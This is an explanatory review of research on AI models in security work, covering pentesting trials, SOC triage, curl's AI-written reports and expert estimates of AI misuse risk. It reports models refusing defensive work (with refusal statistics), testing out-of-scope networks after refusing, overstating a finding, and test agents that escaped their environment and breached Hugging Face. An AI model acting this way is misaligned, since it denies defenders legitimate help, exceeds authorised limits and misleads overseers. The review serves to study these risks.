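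The assisted testers intervened 1,131 times, or about once every eight or nine minutes per tester. In nearly half of these interventions, they told the model what to do next. Penetration testers who use an agent therefore still work actively, but more of their work is deciding what to do next.

### Going out of scope

The testers who directed the model often failed to keep it within the agreed limits. Four testers made 87% of the 505 out-of-scope actions, but even without those four and their partners, 11 of 16 assisted testers went out of scope, compared with 2 of 16 unassisted ones. The count of 505 is conservative in one way, since a scan of an entire forbidden network counts as a single action.

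In one case, the model suggested testing an off-limits network, and the tester picked that option from a list. The model later identified the network as outside the original limits but continued because the tester had approved it. In another case, the model refused to test forbidden networks, then tested them later in the same session.

The survey points to the same problem. Among people who hand the whole goal to a model, 43% named breaches of scope or safety limits as a main problem, compared with 1 of the 18 people who use models for small pieces of help.

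Lin and colleagues saw no out-of-scope activity from their agents. A person watched each agent, mainly to stop it if necessary, whereas the testers in the 2026 trial were also trying to find as much as possible. Yu and colleagues recommend blocking forbidden addresses at the network level, which doesn't depend on the tester's attention or the model's memory.

### Who gains most?

Basque and colleagues studied reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. The participants, 24 self-described experts and 24 novices, could use models from the GPT-4o generation. The researchers scored each written solution for understanding and divided the score by the time taken.

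Novices gained understanding about 98% faster with a model. This measure combines speed and depth, so they didn't necessarily understand twice as much. Experts showed no significant change. The model helped them get through standard algorithms much faster, but they spent longer on two pieces of code that the researchers had written for the tasks.

The researchers found no significant difference between novices with a model and experts, and concluded that the novices matched the experts. But a study this small could easily miss a real difference. To show that one group is about as good as another, researchers have to choose the largest gap they would tolerate and check whether the data rule out anything bigger.

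In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine newer models, working alone, the same two tasks as the human participants. They compared the models with the ten participants who had the fastest rate of understanding on each task, and set a limit of one point out of seven. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 met the standard on both tasks.

| | Top ten people | The three best models |
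|---|---|---|
| Score on the first task (out of 7) | 6.7 | 6.6 to 6.8 |
| Score on the second task (out of 7) | 5.5 | 6.0 to 6.2 |
| Average time on the first task | 75 minutes | 10.5 minutes |
| Average time on the second task | 47 minutes | 11 minutes |

The other six models did worse, and two of them scored zero on every attempt at the first task. The result for the best three also has limitations. Basque and colleagues had published the solutions in February 2026, so newer models may have seen them in training. The people in the reference group may have had help from a model, as half of all participants did on any given task. Each program also had only 26 functions, and real programs are often much larger. In some of the categories that Doria and colleagues sampled, more than a third of the programs were too big for even a model with a very large working memory to read in full.

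The newer study didn't test people working with a model, so it can't show whether experts would gain more from a 2026 model than they did from GPT-4o. They might, since the best models now do well on these tasks. But an expert who checks every step could also be slower than the model alone.

Experience with AI, as well as security expertise, may affect how well people do security tasks with an AI assistant. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) observed 41 participants, mostly undergraduates, in a 24-hour CTF with newly written puzzles. All of them could use an AI assistant, so the study doesn't measure how much access to one improved their results. Participants with a lot of experience using AI for security puzzles succeeded in 62% of the tasks they took to the assistant, compared with 27% for those with little. Most participants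 who were experienced with AI but knew little about security still achieved intermediate or high scores.

Basque and colleagues, by contrast, found no link between experience with models and performance, possibly because the tools differed. Their participants mostly clicked on ready-made functions such as "summarise", which need no skill in writing prompts, while the CTF players had to describe the problem themselves. Another possible explanation is that Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by how many security challenges people had solved with AI, which partly reflects their skill at solving such challenges.

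Four agents, each tried with three models, attempted the same CTF puzzles without human help. The best of these twelve combinations scored 4,900 of 7,700 points in about four hours, enough for second place among the human teams. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also available to the participants. Picking the best of twelve somewhat overstates the agents' performance. Still, the result suggests that many people got less out of the model than a good scaffold did, and the researchers attribute much of this gap to vague prompts and missing context.

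*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) reports a similar pattern from another set of competitions, in which teams that gave AI more autonomy completed more challenges. More capable teams may be more likely to set up autonomous agents, so the autonomy may not have caused all of the difference.

### Checking the output

People often check a model's output less carefully than they intend. Before the CTF, most of Tang and colleagues' participants said they preferred to understand a command before running it. During the competition, they typically gave the assistant a command's output 23 seconds after it suggested the command, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions. Running an unfamiliar command is fairly safe in a CTF, but it could do real damage on a client's network.

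Unchecked suggestions can also waste time. In the reverse-engineering study, three people using a model reported a flaw that didn't exist because the model had suggested it, and each spent more than three times as long as average on that code. But overall, mistakes were no more common with a model than without one. Ten solutions in each condition contained at least one misunderstanding.

*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) studied the summaries that analysts write at the end of an investigation. The study involved 18 Google analysts, 50 past incidents and Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model. In side-by-side comparisons, the analysts preferred the original human summary 61% of the time. The model's summaries often left out important details or got facts wrong, for example by describing repairs that nobody had made.

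The results looked much better when analysts edited the model's draft. Two other analysts preferred the edited version in 77% of comparisons and the original summary in 11%. But the originals came from ordinary working days in 2022 and 2023, while the edited versions came from people who knew they were in a study of summary quality. Participants had written some summaries from scratch during the experiment, and comparing the edited drafts with those would have been a fairer test of the model's contribution.

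Editing a draft took an average of 250 seconds, compared with 310 for writing from scratch. The sample was small, so the difference could be due to chance. The times include reading about the incident, which an analyst who had just investigated it wouldn't need to do.

Three of the studies allow a rough comparison of how often reviewers found fault with the work:

| Work | What reviewers objected to | People alone | Model alone | People with a model |
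|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of the university network | Invalid submissions | 3% | 32% (ARTEMIS) | – |
| Trial with 20 pairs | Findings that were unsupported or not distinct | About 19% | – | 26% |
| Incident summaries | Factual errors | 4% | 42% | – |

In the trial with 20 pairs, having a model raised the rejection rate only moderately. It had a larger effect on the amount of material to review, as the assisted group submitted 411 possible findings and the unassisted group 139. The model cost only about 5% as much as the participants' pay, so a company that buys such a test could easily spend more on staff time to review the report than on the model.

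Some of the errors were easy to fix once a tester asked about them. One tester submitted a model's overstated claim about what it had achieved with a suspected flaw in a password-reset page. Another tester, whose model had found the same flaw, told it to state that the attack was incomplete, and that report was accurate. Yu and colleagues recommend that tools link every finding to its evidence, much as the screenshots did for the university analysts who worked with Banstola and colleagues' agent.

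## Why do benchmark results and practitioners' accounts differ?

By late 2026, two OpenAI models could take over Zero Energy, AISI's hardened test network, without human help. Yet most of the security staff Thurner and colleagues interviewed would not let a model close an alert unless a person checked it. These findings are compatible because the most impressive test results are about attacking, where success can be proven, while the staff were talking mainly about defence, where a mistake can go unnoticed for months and someone is held responsible for it.

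At least six things could explain the difference, and several of them probably apply at once.

| Possible explanation | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| Practitioner studies cover older models | Well supported, but only part of the explanation |
| Tests measure attack, while practitioners describe defence | Well supported |
| Models lack knowledge of the organisation | Well supported as a cause of some errors, but nobody knows how many |
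| Checking the output takes too long | Well supported for vulnerability reports, less so for alerts |
| People don't want to answer for a model's mistakes | Well supported as a reason people give; its effect on their behaviour is conjecture |
| Safeguards are off in tests but on in products | Well supported for work that resembles attacking; conjecture as a reason for distrusting alert triage |

### Older models

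The interviews began in January 2025, so some of the opinions are about much weaker models than the ones in recent tests.

The curl project provides good evidence that practitioners change their minds when the tools improve. Curl is a free program for transferring data, installed on billions of devices. Outsiders report suspected vulnerabilities to its maintainers, and in 2025 many of these reports were AI-written nonsense. Open Source Security's *curl vs AI with Daniel Stenberg* (2025) describes one that included debugging information for functions that did not exist. The project stopped paying for reports in February 2026. By that spring the nonsense had practically gone, according to *ignore the slop* (2026), by Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer. Almost every report still involved AI, but 15% to 16% now described a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as before AI-written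 reports became common.

Ending the payments may have discouraged some of the worst reporters, so better models may not account for all of the improvement. But etn.se's *New problem* reports that the maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js described a similar change in their projects.

The age of the models is only part of the explanation, because two maintainers could have formed opposite opinions of AI in the same month, depending on who sent them reports. In autumn 2025, while curl was still receiving nonsense reports, two researchers with specialised AI tools sent it more than 400 suspected problems. The maintainers made about 50 fixes from the first list alone, and Stenberg found few complete false alarms. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes the same mixture of poor reports and valuable discoveries.

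### Attack scores and defensive work

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index. Only one of them, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, is explicitly about defence, and it has models read threat reports and write rules to detect the behaviour described in them.

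Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on this index, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI concluded that the model was a major advance in developing exploits, but was less sure about its ability to find vulnerabilities, a skill on which no benchmark could still separate the best models. At 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Epoch AI points out that the increase could come from more searching rather than from a model that is better at finding vulnerabilities.

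Curl's maintainers had a less dramatic experience with Mythos Preview. In May, someone with access to the model used it to scan curl's code, and it reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the maintainers accepted one, of low severity. They classed another as an ordinary bug and three as false positives (Epoch counts four). The model also described about twenty other bugs, with very few errors. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing".

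That conclusion doesn't conflict with Epoch's index. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so fewer easy-to-find flaws remained. The scan also didn't test exploit development, where Epoch found the clearest improvement. Maintainers care about what a new tool adds to the ones they already use, which a benchmark score doesn't measure.

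Attack scores are also a poor guide to defensive ability. Kassianik and colleagues tested the same models on Cybench's attack puzzles and on the BOTS investigation exercise, with a spending limit of $2.10 per attempt in both.

| Model | Attack puzzles solved | Investigation points earned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 93.9% |

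Of these three models, the one that scored highest on investigation scored lowest on attack. The table doesn't show whether attack or defence is harder, because the percentages measure different things and some models had partly memorised the BOTS answers. But it is evidence against the idea that models are simply bad at defence.

Another advantage of attack tasks is that success is easy to confirm. A working exploit proves that the flaw is real, and Epoch thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview reported few false vulnerabilities. No such proof is available when a model correctly dismisses an alert.

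Results from defensive benchmarks match practitioners' accounts more closely than results from attack benchmarks do. SOC staff complain about models that flag harmless activity and worry about models that dismiss real attacks, and researchers have measured both problems. Anand and colleagues concluded that the models they tested too readily treated ordinary log entries as suspicious. The simpler agent designs in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* dismissed many real attacks.

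### Twenty attacks in 2,000 alerts

Even an accurate model can be frustrating to work with when real attacks are rare. Suppose a SOC receives 2,000 alerts, of which 20 are real attacks. A model catches 18 of the attacks and wrongly flags 99 of the harmless alerts.

| | Model flags it | Model dismisses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 99 | 1,881 | 1,980 |
| Total | 117 | 1,883 | 2,000 |

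The model is right about 1,899 alerts (18 + 1,881), so its accuracy is about 95%. But only 18 of its 117 flags, or about 15%, are real, and an analyst who works through them will find that the rest are false alarms. Accuracy is also misleading for comparing tools here, because a program that called every alert harmless would score 99% and catch nothing.

The same model would look much better on a test with equal numbers of real attacks and harmless alerts. With 50 of each, it would catch 45 attacks and wrongly flag two or three harmless alerts. Its accuracy would fall slightly, to about 92.5%, but about 95% of the alerts it flagged would be real attacks.

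Some published tests mix real attacks with harmless alerts. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, GPT-5 classified 98 alerts correctly in a set of 100, half of which were real attacks. In a second set of 35 alerts, five of which were real attacks, it classified 34 correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 31 of those 35 correctly (88.6%), only one more than it would have by calling every alert harmless.

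GPT-5 recognised all 80 harmless alerts in the two sets as harmless, but 80 is too few to rule out a troublesome false-alarm rate. The true rate could be as high as about 4.5%, by the method used earlier for Zero Energy. At that rate, the SOC in the example would still get about 90 false alarms.

A SOC might still want the model in the example, because it cuts the number of alerts to review from 2,000 to 117. But that saves work only if nobody reads the other 1,883, which include two real attacks. A vendor could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy even if the customer's analysts were right to complain that most of the flags were wrong.

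### Tasks and workflows

SentinelLABS's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* argues that benchmarks measure tasks rather than workflows. SentinelLABS is part of SentinelOne, a security vendor with a commercial interest in how customers judge AI tools. It reviewed ExCyTIn-Bench, CyberSOCEval, CTIBench and CyberSecEval 3. In all four, the test designers chose the question, and in most they also selected the evidence. A real team has to decide which alerts in a queue deserve attention, share cases among colleagues, and revise its theories when new information arrives. None of the four benchmarks measures how long a team takes to detect or contain an attack.

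Researchers outside the industry have made similar criticisms. Abuadbba, Hicks and colleagues (2025), in *From Promise to Peril*, wrote that most evaluations of security AI take place in controlled environments that lack the complexity of live networks. *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026) criticises earlier work for focusing on isolated subtasks such as detection or summarising.

SentinelLABS overstates parts of its case. It says that all of today's benchmarks use language models to evaluate other language models, but a program marks the answers in CyberSOCEval. It also cites 0.368 as the best score on ExCyTIn-Bench, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 0.606 by late 2025. It relies on similarly old results to claim that general progress in reasoning brings little benefit in security.

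Some newer tests address part of the criticism. In ALERT-BENCH, the agent has to search for the evidence itself. *SIR-Bench* (2026) has 794 cases based on 129 anonymised incident patterns. Cases are scored on the assumption that nothing happened unless the agent finds concrete evidence beyond the alert, so an agent can't do well by confidently restating the alert. *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* uses logs and incident tickets from working SOCs to test a system that covers detection, log searches and incident resolution.

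These tests still omit a lot of the job. In ALERT-BENCH, the agent never has to choose between two urgent alerts, and the attacker can't react to its decisions because the logs are recorded. Attack alerts also make up 18% of the total, far more than in a typical SOC. Neither *SIR-Bench* nor ALERT-BENCH measures what happens after a tired analyst receives the agent's conclusion. Zero Energy tests a long attack workflow, but nobody is defending the network.

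### Knowledge of the organisation

Security staff often blame a model's mistakes on missing information about their organisation. One model, for example, kept reporting nightly backups as data theft. Such information matters less in benchmarks, because the test has to include everything the agent needs to answer correctly.

Mythos Preview's report on curl contained similar errors. Its three false positives were about shortcomings that curl's documentation already described and that the maintainers did not consider vulnerabilities. Stenberg finds that AI tools are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, though he says the same of human reporters.

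But curl's documentation is public, so supplying more information may not have been enough. The results from ALERT-BENCH raise the same doubt. AIDA missed far fewer attacks than simpler agent designs did with the same model and data. It did nearly as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, as with GPT-4.1. AIDA still needs testing on other attacks, but these results suggest that SOC staff may blame missing context for some failures that are due to poor investigation.

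An experiment could separate the two causes by giving one model the same alerts with and without the organisation's own records. The interviews can't separate them, so the claim that missing knowledge is the main problem remains conjecture.

### The cost of checking

Benchmark cost figures usually leave out the time people spend reviewing the model's answers. Claude Opus 4.8 cost less than a dollar per question in the BOTS test, but Kassianik and colleagues exclude analysts' review time from their figures. At $60 an hour, one minute of review would cost a dollar, more than the model's answer.

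In the 2,000-alert example, checking the 117 flagged alerts at ten minutes each would take almost 20 hours, instead of 333 hours for every alert. But a SOC that also requires a person to review every dismissal, as most of the interviewees would, loses nearly all of that saving.

Curl's experience shows that better output can increase maintainers' workload. By about the middle of 2026, the project was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025. Only 15% to 16% are confirmed, so the maintainers have to investigate six or seven reports for each vulnerability. Many of the others describe real bugs, so investigating them isn't wasted work, but it takes time. Confirmed reports also take time, because the maintainers have to write a fix, work out when the flaw appeared and publish an explanation. In April, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as "spending hours per day on this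 now". Later, Stenberg was spending nearly all of his time on reports and worrying about his colleagues' health.

A maintainer can therefore believe that AI is excellent at finding flaws and still dread its output. This is why Epoch's finding about false positives matters. If Mythos Preview finds the same flaws as an older model but reports fewer false ones, both would score the same on a benchmark that counts only discoveries, but the people checking the reports would notice the difference.

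There is less evidence about the effort of checking alerts. The best comes from the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, where analysts hardly used an agent until its reports included screenshots that they could check quickly.

### Responsibility for mistakes

Most of the penetration testers in Yu and colleagues' survey said they would want to keep control even of a very capable model. Stenberg uses AI tools to review code and considers them much better at finding flaws than traditional analysers, but he insists that the maintainers take responsibility for every line they accept. His reluctance to hand over decisions therefore can't come only from a low opinion of the technology.

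Practitioners may have to explain to a customer why nobody stopped a ransomware attack, but a benchmark score doesn't reflect how serious an error would be in practice. A model that answers 94% of the questions correctly scores 94%, regardless of which questions it gets wrong.

People may not act in line with what they say about responsibility. Some interviewees thought analysts feel less personally accountable when they share a decision with an AI system, which could make them check less. Many also described strong competitive pressure to adopt models. To find out how much responsibility affects behaviour, researchers would have to compare teams that use the same tool under different rules about who answers for its mistakes.

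### Refusals

Developers often test a model's attack skills with its safeguards off, but most customers get the model with them on. Kassianik and colleagues left the safeguards on, which markedly affected the results of the three GPT-5.6 models. Each model made 117 attempts at the Cybench puzzles.

| Model | Attempts refused | Success rate, all attempts | Success rate, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
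| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79.5% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | 100% |

Sol, the largest of the three, came last because it refused so often. It succeeded in all 11 attempts it did not refuse, but those may have been on unusually easy puzzles. The last column therefore doesn't show how Sol would have done on the full set if it had not refused.

Defenders run into refusals too, because they have to study attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defended computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague answers with no usable detail as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems more secure, 34.3% of those about malware analysis, and none of those about log analysis.

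Telling the models that the work was authorised seemed to make them more likely to refuse. They refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation. When the researchers removed those statements from the refused requests, the refusal rate for the same set of tasks fell to 13.7%. The study tested three models from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date.

Commercial models were still refusing some defensive work in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents came from an OpenAI test that had got out of its intended environment, according to Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that commercial models blocked the company's requests to analyse the attack because the requests contained real attack commands. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run on their own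 computers, and used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which they estimate took hours instead of days. Hugging Face also credits a language-model triage system with helping to detect the intrusion.

In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, but gave no figure. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that its safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work" and describes two less-restricted kinds of access for approved users. On OpenAI's own set of advanced requests, the ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. Removing the external filters raised this only to 2.0%, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Most of the refusals in this test therefore came from the model's training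 rather than the filters. The requests involved tasks such as getting past login systems, so the 1.5% is weak evidence of how often Sol would refuse a typical SOC analyst.

Refusals help explain why a product may do much less than its developer's test results suggest, but they explain less well why SOC staff want to make the final decision about an alert. None of the five technical challenges that Thurner and colleagues identified was about refusals, and Sol did not refuse any of the BOTS investigation questions.

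## How can test scores and practitioners' knowledge be combined?

A test score shows what a model did under fixed conditions. Practitioners know things the test leaves out, such as which step of an attack usually fails and which mistakes do lasting damage. Researchers have tried to combine the two by asking experts to turn scores into estimates of real-world harm, and by designing tests around practitioners' needs. The experts' estimates vary widely, and there is little data on actual attacks to check them against. OpenAI has nevertheless used both scores and expert testing to decide how to release a model.

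### Why a solved task is not a measured risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a model's success on a test task is not itself evidence of risk. A normal risk assessment identifies something that could cause harm, then estimates how often it will happen and how bad the consequences will be. A benchmark covers the first part and some of the second, because attackers are more likely to use a model that works. It doesn't show whether they have a reason to use it or how much damage would follow.

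To judge how often attackers would use a capability, Lukošiūtė and Swanda would ask four further questions:

- Does it make an existing operation much cheaper?
- Does it let attackers pursue many more victims at once?
- Can people with little technical skill use it?
- Are attackers at least as likely to get past defences with it as without it?

To judge the impact, they would ask who is likely to adopt it, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it lets beginners do what only experts could do before.

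Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal information or gain access. Studies had shown that models can write convincing phishing emails, but the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group saw a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a free provider of web addresses. So writing the emails was probably not what limited scammers. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If Herley is right, researchers who test how convincing a model's emails are have been measuring the wrong skill.

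The argument is stronger than the phishing figures used to support it. The figures count reported attempts, so they could miss a rise in the share that succeed, and one year is a short time for criminals to change their methods. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that adoption may be gradual.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda tried their framework once, on attackers who ask a chatbot for help with small technical tasks. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed to help with at least 90% of 100 neutrally worded requests, and answered between 33% and 55% correctly. They judged the danger moderate, lower than those figures alone might suggest, because the models sped up known methods without enabling new ones, and users still needed technical knowledge.

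The framework has no weights or scale, so another expert could answer the same questions and reach a different verdict. The researchers' verdict also applies to models from 2024, and they wrote that they might worry more about a freely downloadable model with no safety training and much higher accuracy.

One objection is that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so testing all of them gives an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda reply that researchers have limited time and need a way to set priorities. Both points seem right. Automatic tests can cover many capabilities while experts study the few that look most useful to attackers.

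### Asking experts for a probability

Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting judgements about something that nobody can measure directly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried it on language models in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*.

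The scenario was a criminal group's attack on a large US company. The experts estimated the chance of success at only one step, developing and installing malware after the group had gained access. Professional forecasters in another study had put this chance at 25% for a group without a language model.

The experts then read descriptions of five puzzles from Cybench. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in 7 minutes and the hardest in 330. For each puzzle, the experts assumed it was the hardest one a model could reliably solve and estimated the criminals' chance of success with that model's help.

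The experts had 15 minutes per puzzle. They worked alone for seven and a half minutes, spent five reviewing and discussing one another's estimates, and used the rest to revise their own. The discussion was for clearing up misunderstandings and sharing evidence, and the experts did not have to agree. The researchers averaged the final estimates.

Of 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven completed the two-hour workshop. The researchers excluded two who had misread the question. They concluded that the models of the time raised the criminals' chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

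The second range is wide mainly because the experts worked in two groups that reached different conclusions. The averages below use the published individual estimates, which came from seven people for the first two puzzles and five for the others.

| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle the model can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
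| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 330 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development involves many connected problems, so success on isolated puzzles would carry over poorly. Group B added that few people know how to use a model effectively for such work.

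For the hardest puzzle, the five answers average about 58%, but nobody answered close to that. Three people said 70% or 75%, and two said 38%. The members of each group had talked to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had answered independently. One member of group B wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard the puzzle was to whether it resembled a real network. With different people in each group, the gap between the groups might have been smaller.

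### The inference gap

Murray and colleagues think the two groups' disagreement shows how wide the inference gap can be. Both groups had the same information about the puzzles but disagreed about how much the puzzles have in common with crime, so a more accurate Cybench score would not have settled the matter.

Part of the gap came from vague questions. Participants asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and how skilled they were at using models. Some assumed the model could solve a puzzle every time, and others assumed it had done so once. Writing a more detailed scenario would be an easy way to remove these differences. The order of the puzzles may also have affected the estimates, since some participants felt pushed to raise theirs each time a harder puzzle appeared.

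Closing the rest of the gap requires different evidence. Murray and colleagues wrote that "building more CTFs won't help" and recommended tests closer to the real task, including uplift studies such as the one Yu and colleagues later ran with penetration testers. They also suggested combining methods with unrelated weaknesses, so that the same flaw can't distort all the results.

The workshop's most extreme case, a model that could solve nearly all of Cybench, was hypothetical in March 2025. In 2026, GPT-5.5 came close to it, solving 94% of the benchmark's puzzles in tests by Kassianik and colleagues. It is still unclear which group was closer to the truth, because criminals rarely disclose their failures.

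### From one step to a whole attack

Nine months after the workshop paper, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they estimated the expected loss per year:

loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

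The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of completing each necessary step, which the researchers took from the ATT&CK catalogue.

The figures below are invented to show how the calculation works.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 |
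| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $36 million |

No single factor rises by more than 60%, but the loss is 3.6 times as large. A benchmark is most directly relevant to the chance of success, which accounts for only part of that increase. Disagreements between panels multiply in the same way. If one panel's estimates of the number of groups, the attempts and the damage were each half of another panel's, its estimate of the loss would be one eighth as large.

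The researchers based the figures without AI on police and industry data, case studies and expert review. To estimate the effect of AI, they approached 43 security experts, nine of whom agreed to take part. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability, discuss the estimates with the others and then revise them. Because a study like this takes weeks or months, the human panel covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one real expert checked the results for implausible values.

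On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one. The simulated figures may be too low, as Murray and colleagues suggest, but the human figures could also be too high, because a minority of very high estimates pulled the human average above the middle half of the distribution.

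The models of late 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. They appeared to reduce it for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might get in skilled attackers' way, but the method of averaging also contributed. For quantities, the researchers fitted a distribution whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

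Suppose the lowest, most likely and highest values for attempts per year without AI are 1, 2 and 15. The average, which counts the most likely value four times, is (1 + 8 + 15)/6 = 4. A simulated expert who thinks AI will lead to slightly more attempts might raise the most likely value to 2.5 but narrow the range to between 1 and 4. The average is then (1 + 10 + 4)/6 = 2.5, so it falls even though the expert predicted a rise. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original data.

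The choice of benchmarks is also a problem. The researchers considered about two dozen but used only Cybench and BountyBench. They rejected most of the others for using multiple-choice questions or a language model as the marker. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests social engineering (manipulating people), yet the largest estimated increase from the models of late 2025 was for amateur phishing, which depends on it. That estimate must therefore rest mostly on the simulated experts' general beliefs about AI, and very little on the benchmark score.

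The calculations also assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the model and that defenders don't improve. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They published the figures so that experts could see which assumption they disagree about, and even a poor estimate can be useful for that.

### Can models replace the panel?

*Scalable Delphi* tests simulated experts more fully. In a Delphi study, experts make separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasoning, and revise their estimates. A three-round study usually takes three to four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. In this paper, language models play both the experts and the person who writes the summary.

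Lorenz and Fritz first had the models predict something with a known answer. They hid one AI agent's benchmark score and asked five simulated experts to estimate it from the other agents' scores. The table compares the experts' average error with the error from guessing the mean of the other scores.

| Benchmark | Correlation with true scores (GPT-5.1 / Claude Opus 4.1) | Average error in percentage points (GPT-5.1 / Claude Opus 4.1) | Error from guessing the mean |
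|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 / 0.95 | 5.7 / 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 / 0.98 | 4.5 / 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 / 0.93 | 5.6 / 4.9 | 16.7 |

These are good predictions, but they depend on recognising the agents. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. The BountyBench figures are also inflated because its three kinds of task differ in difficulty. Within a single kind of task, the correlation was about 0.71. The simulated experts gave only one round of answers in this test, so the results don't show that the discussion stage improves accuracy.

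Lorenz and Fritz then repeated the malware workshop with simulated experts. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Claude Opus 4.1 differed from group A by 12.8 points, mostly because it gave higher estimates. GPT-5.1 would have looked like an excellent substitute for the experts if only group A had taken part, but far too alarmist if only group B had.

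They also repeated the ransomware study, which Fritz had worked on. The simulated experts again came close to the human probabilities and disagreed more about numbers of attackers and attempts. They gave much lower figures for ransom payments because, as their written reasoning showed, most started from the average over all victims instead of the size of a payment. They had been told that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay hand over $550,000, so the average they started from was $165,000. With a clearer question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median.

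Using models has an advantage here, because it would be hard to reconvene a human panel to fix one ambiguous question. But the human answers made the mistake easier to notice. A team that uses only simulated experts would need to read the models' reasoning closely to find similar errors.

A group of simulated experts also varies less than a group of people. In the ransomware study, different characters played by the same model gave first estimates that differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and by only 0.5 points after they had read the summary. Different models playing the same character still differed by 4.4 points. A second model is therefore more useful for a second opinion than a new character, which adds little.

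Accurate predictions of benchmark scores don't show that a model's estimates of harm are reliable. A model can predict an agent's score by comparing the agent with similar ones whose scores it has seen. No comparable record shows how many ransomware groups formed after a model reached a certain level, so the same skill may not help in estimating harm. Lorenz and Fritz therefore treat passing the score test as necessary for a reliable method, but not sufficient. Agreement with human experts is supporting evidence, but experts and models may make the same mistakes, especially if they have read the same reports.

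### OpenAI's Critical threshold

A developer can't wait for the inference gap to close before deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. A model reaches Critical, the highest level for cybersecurity, if it can do either of two things:

- Without human help, find zero-days of every level of severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them.
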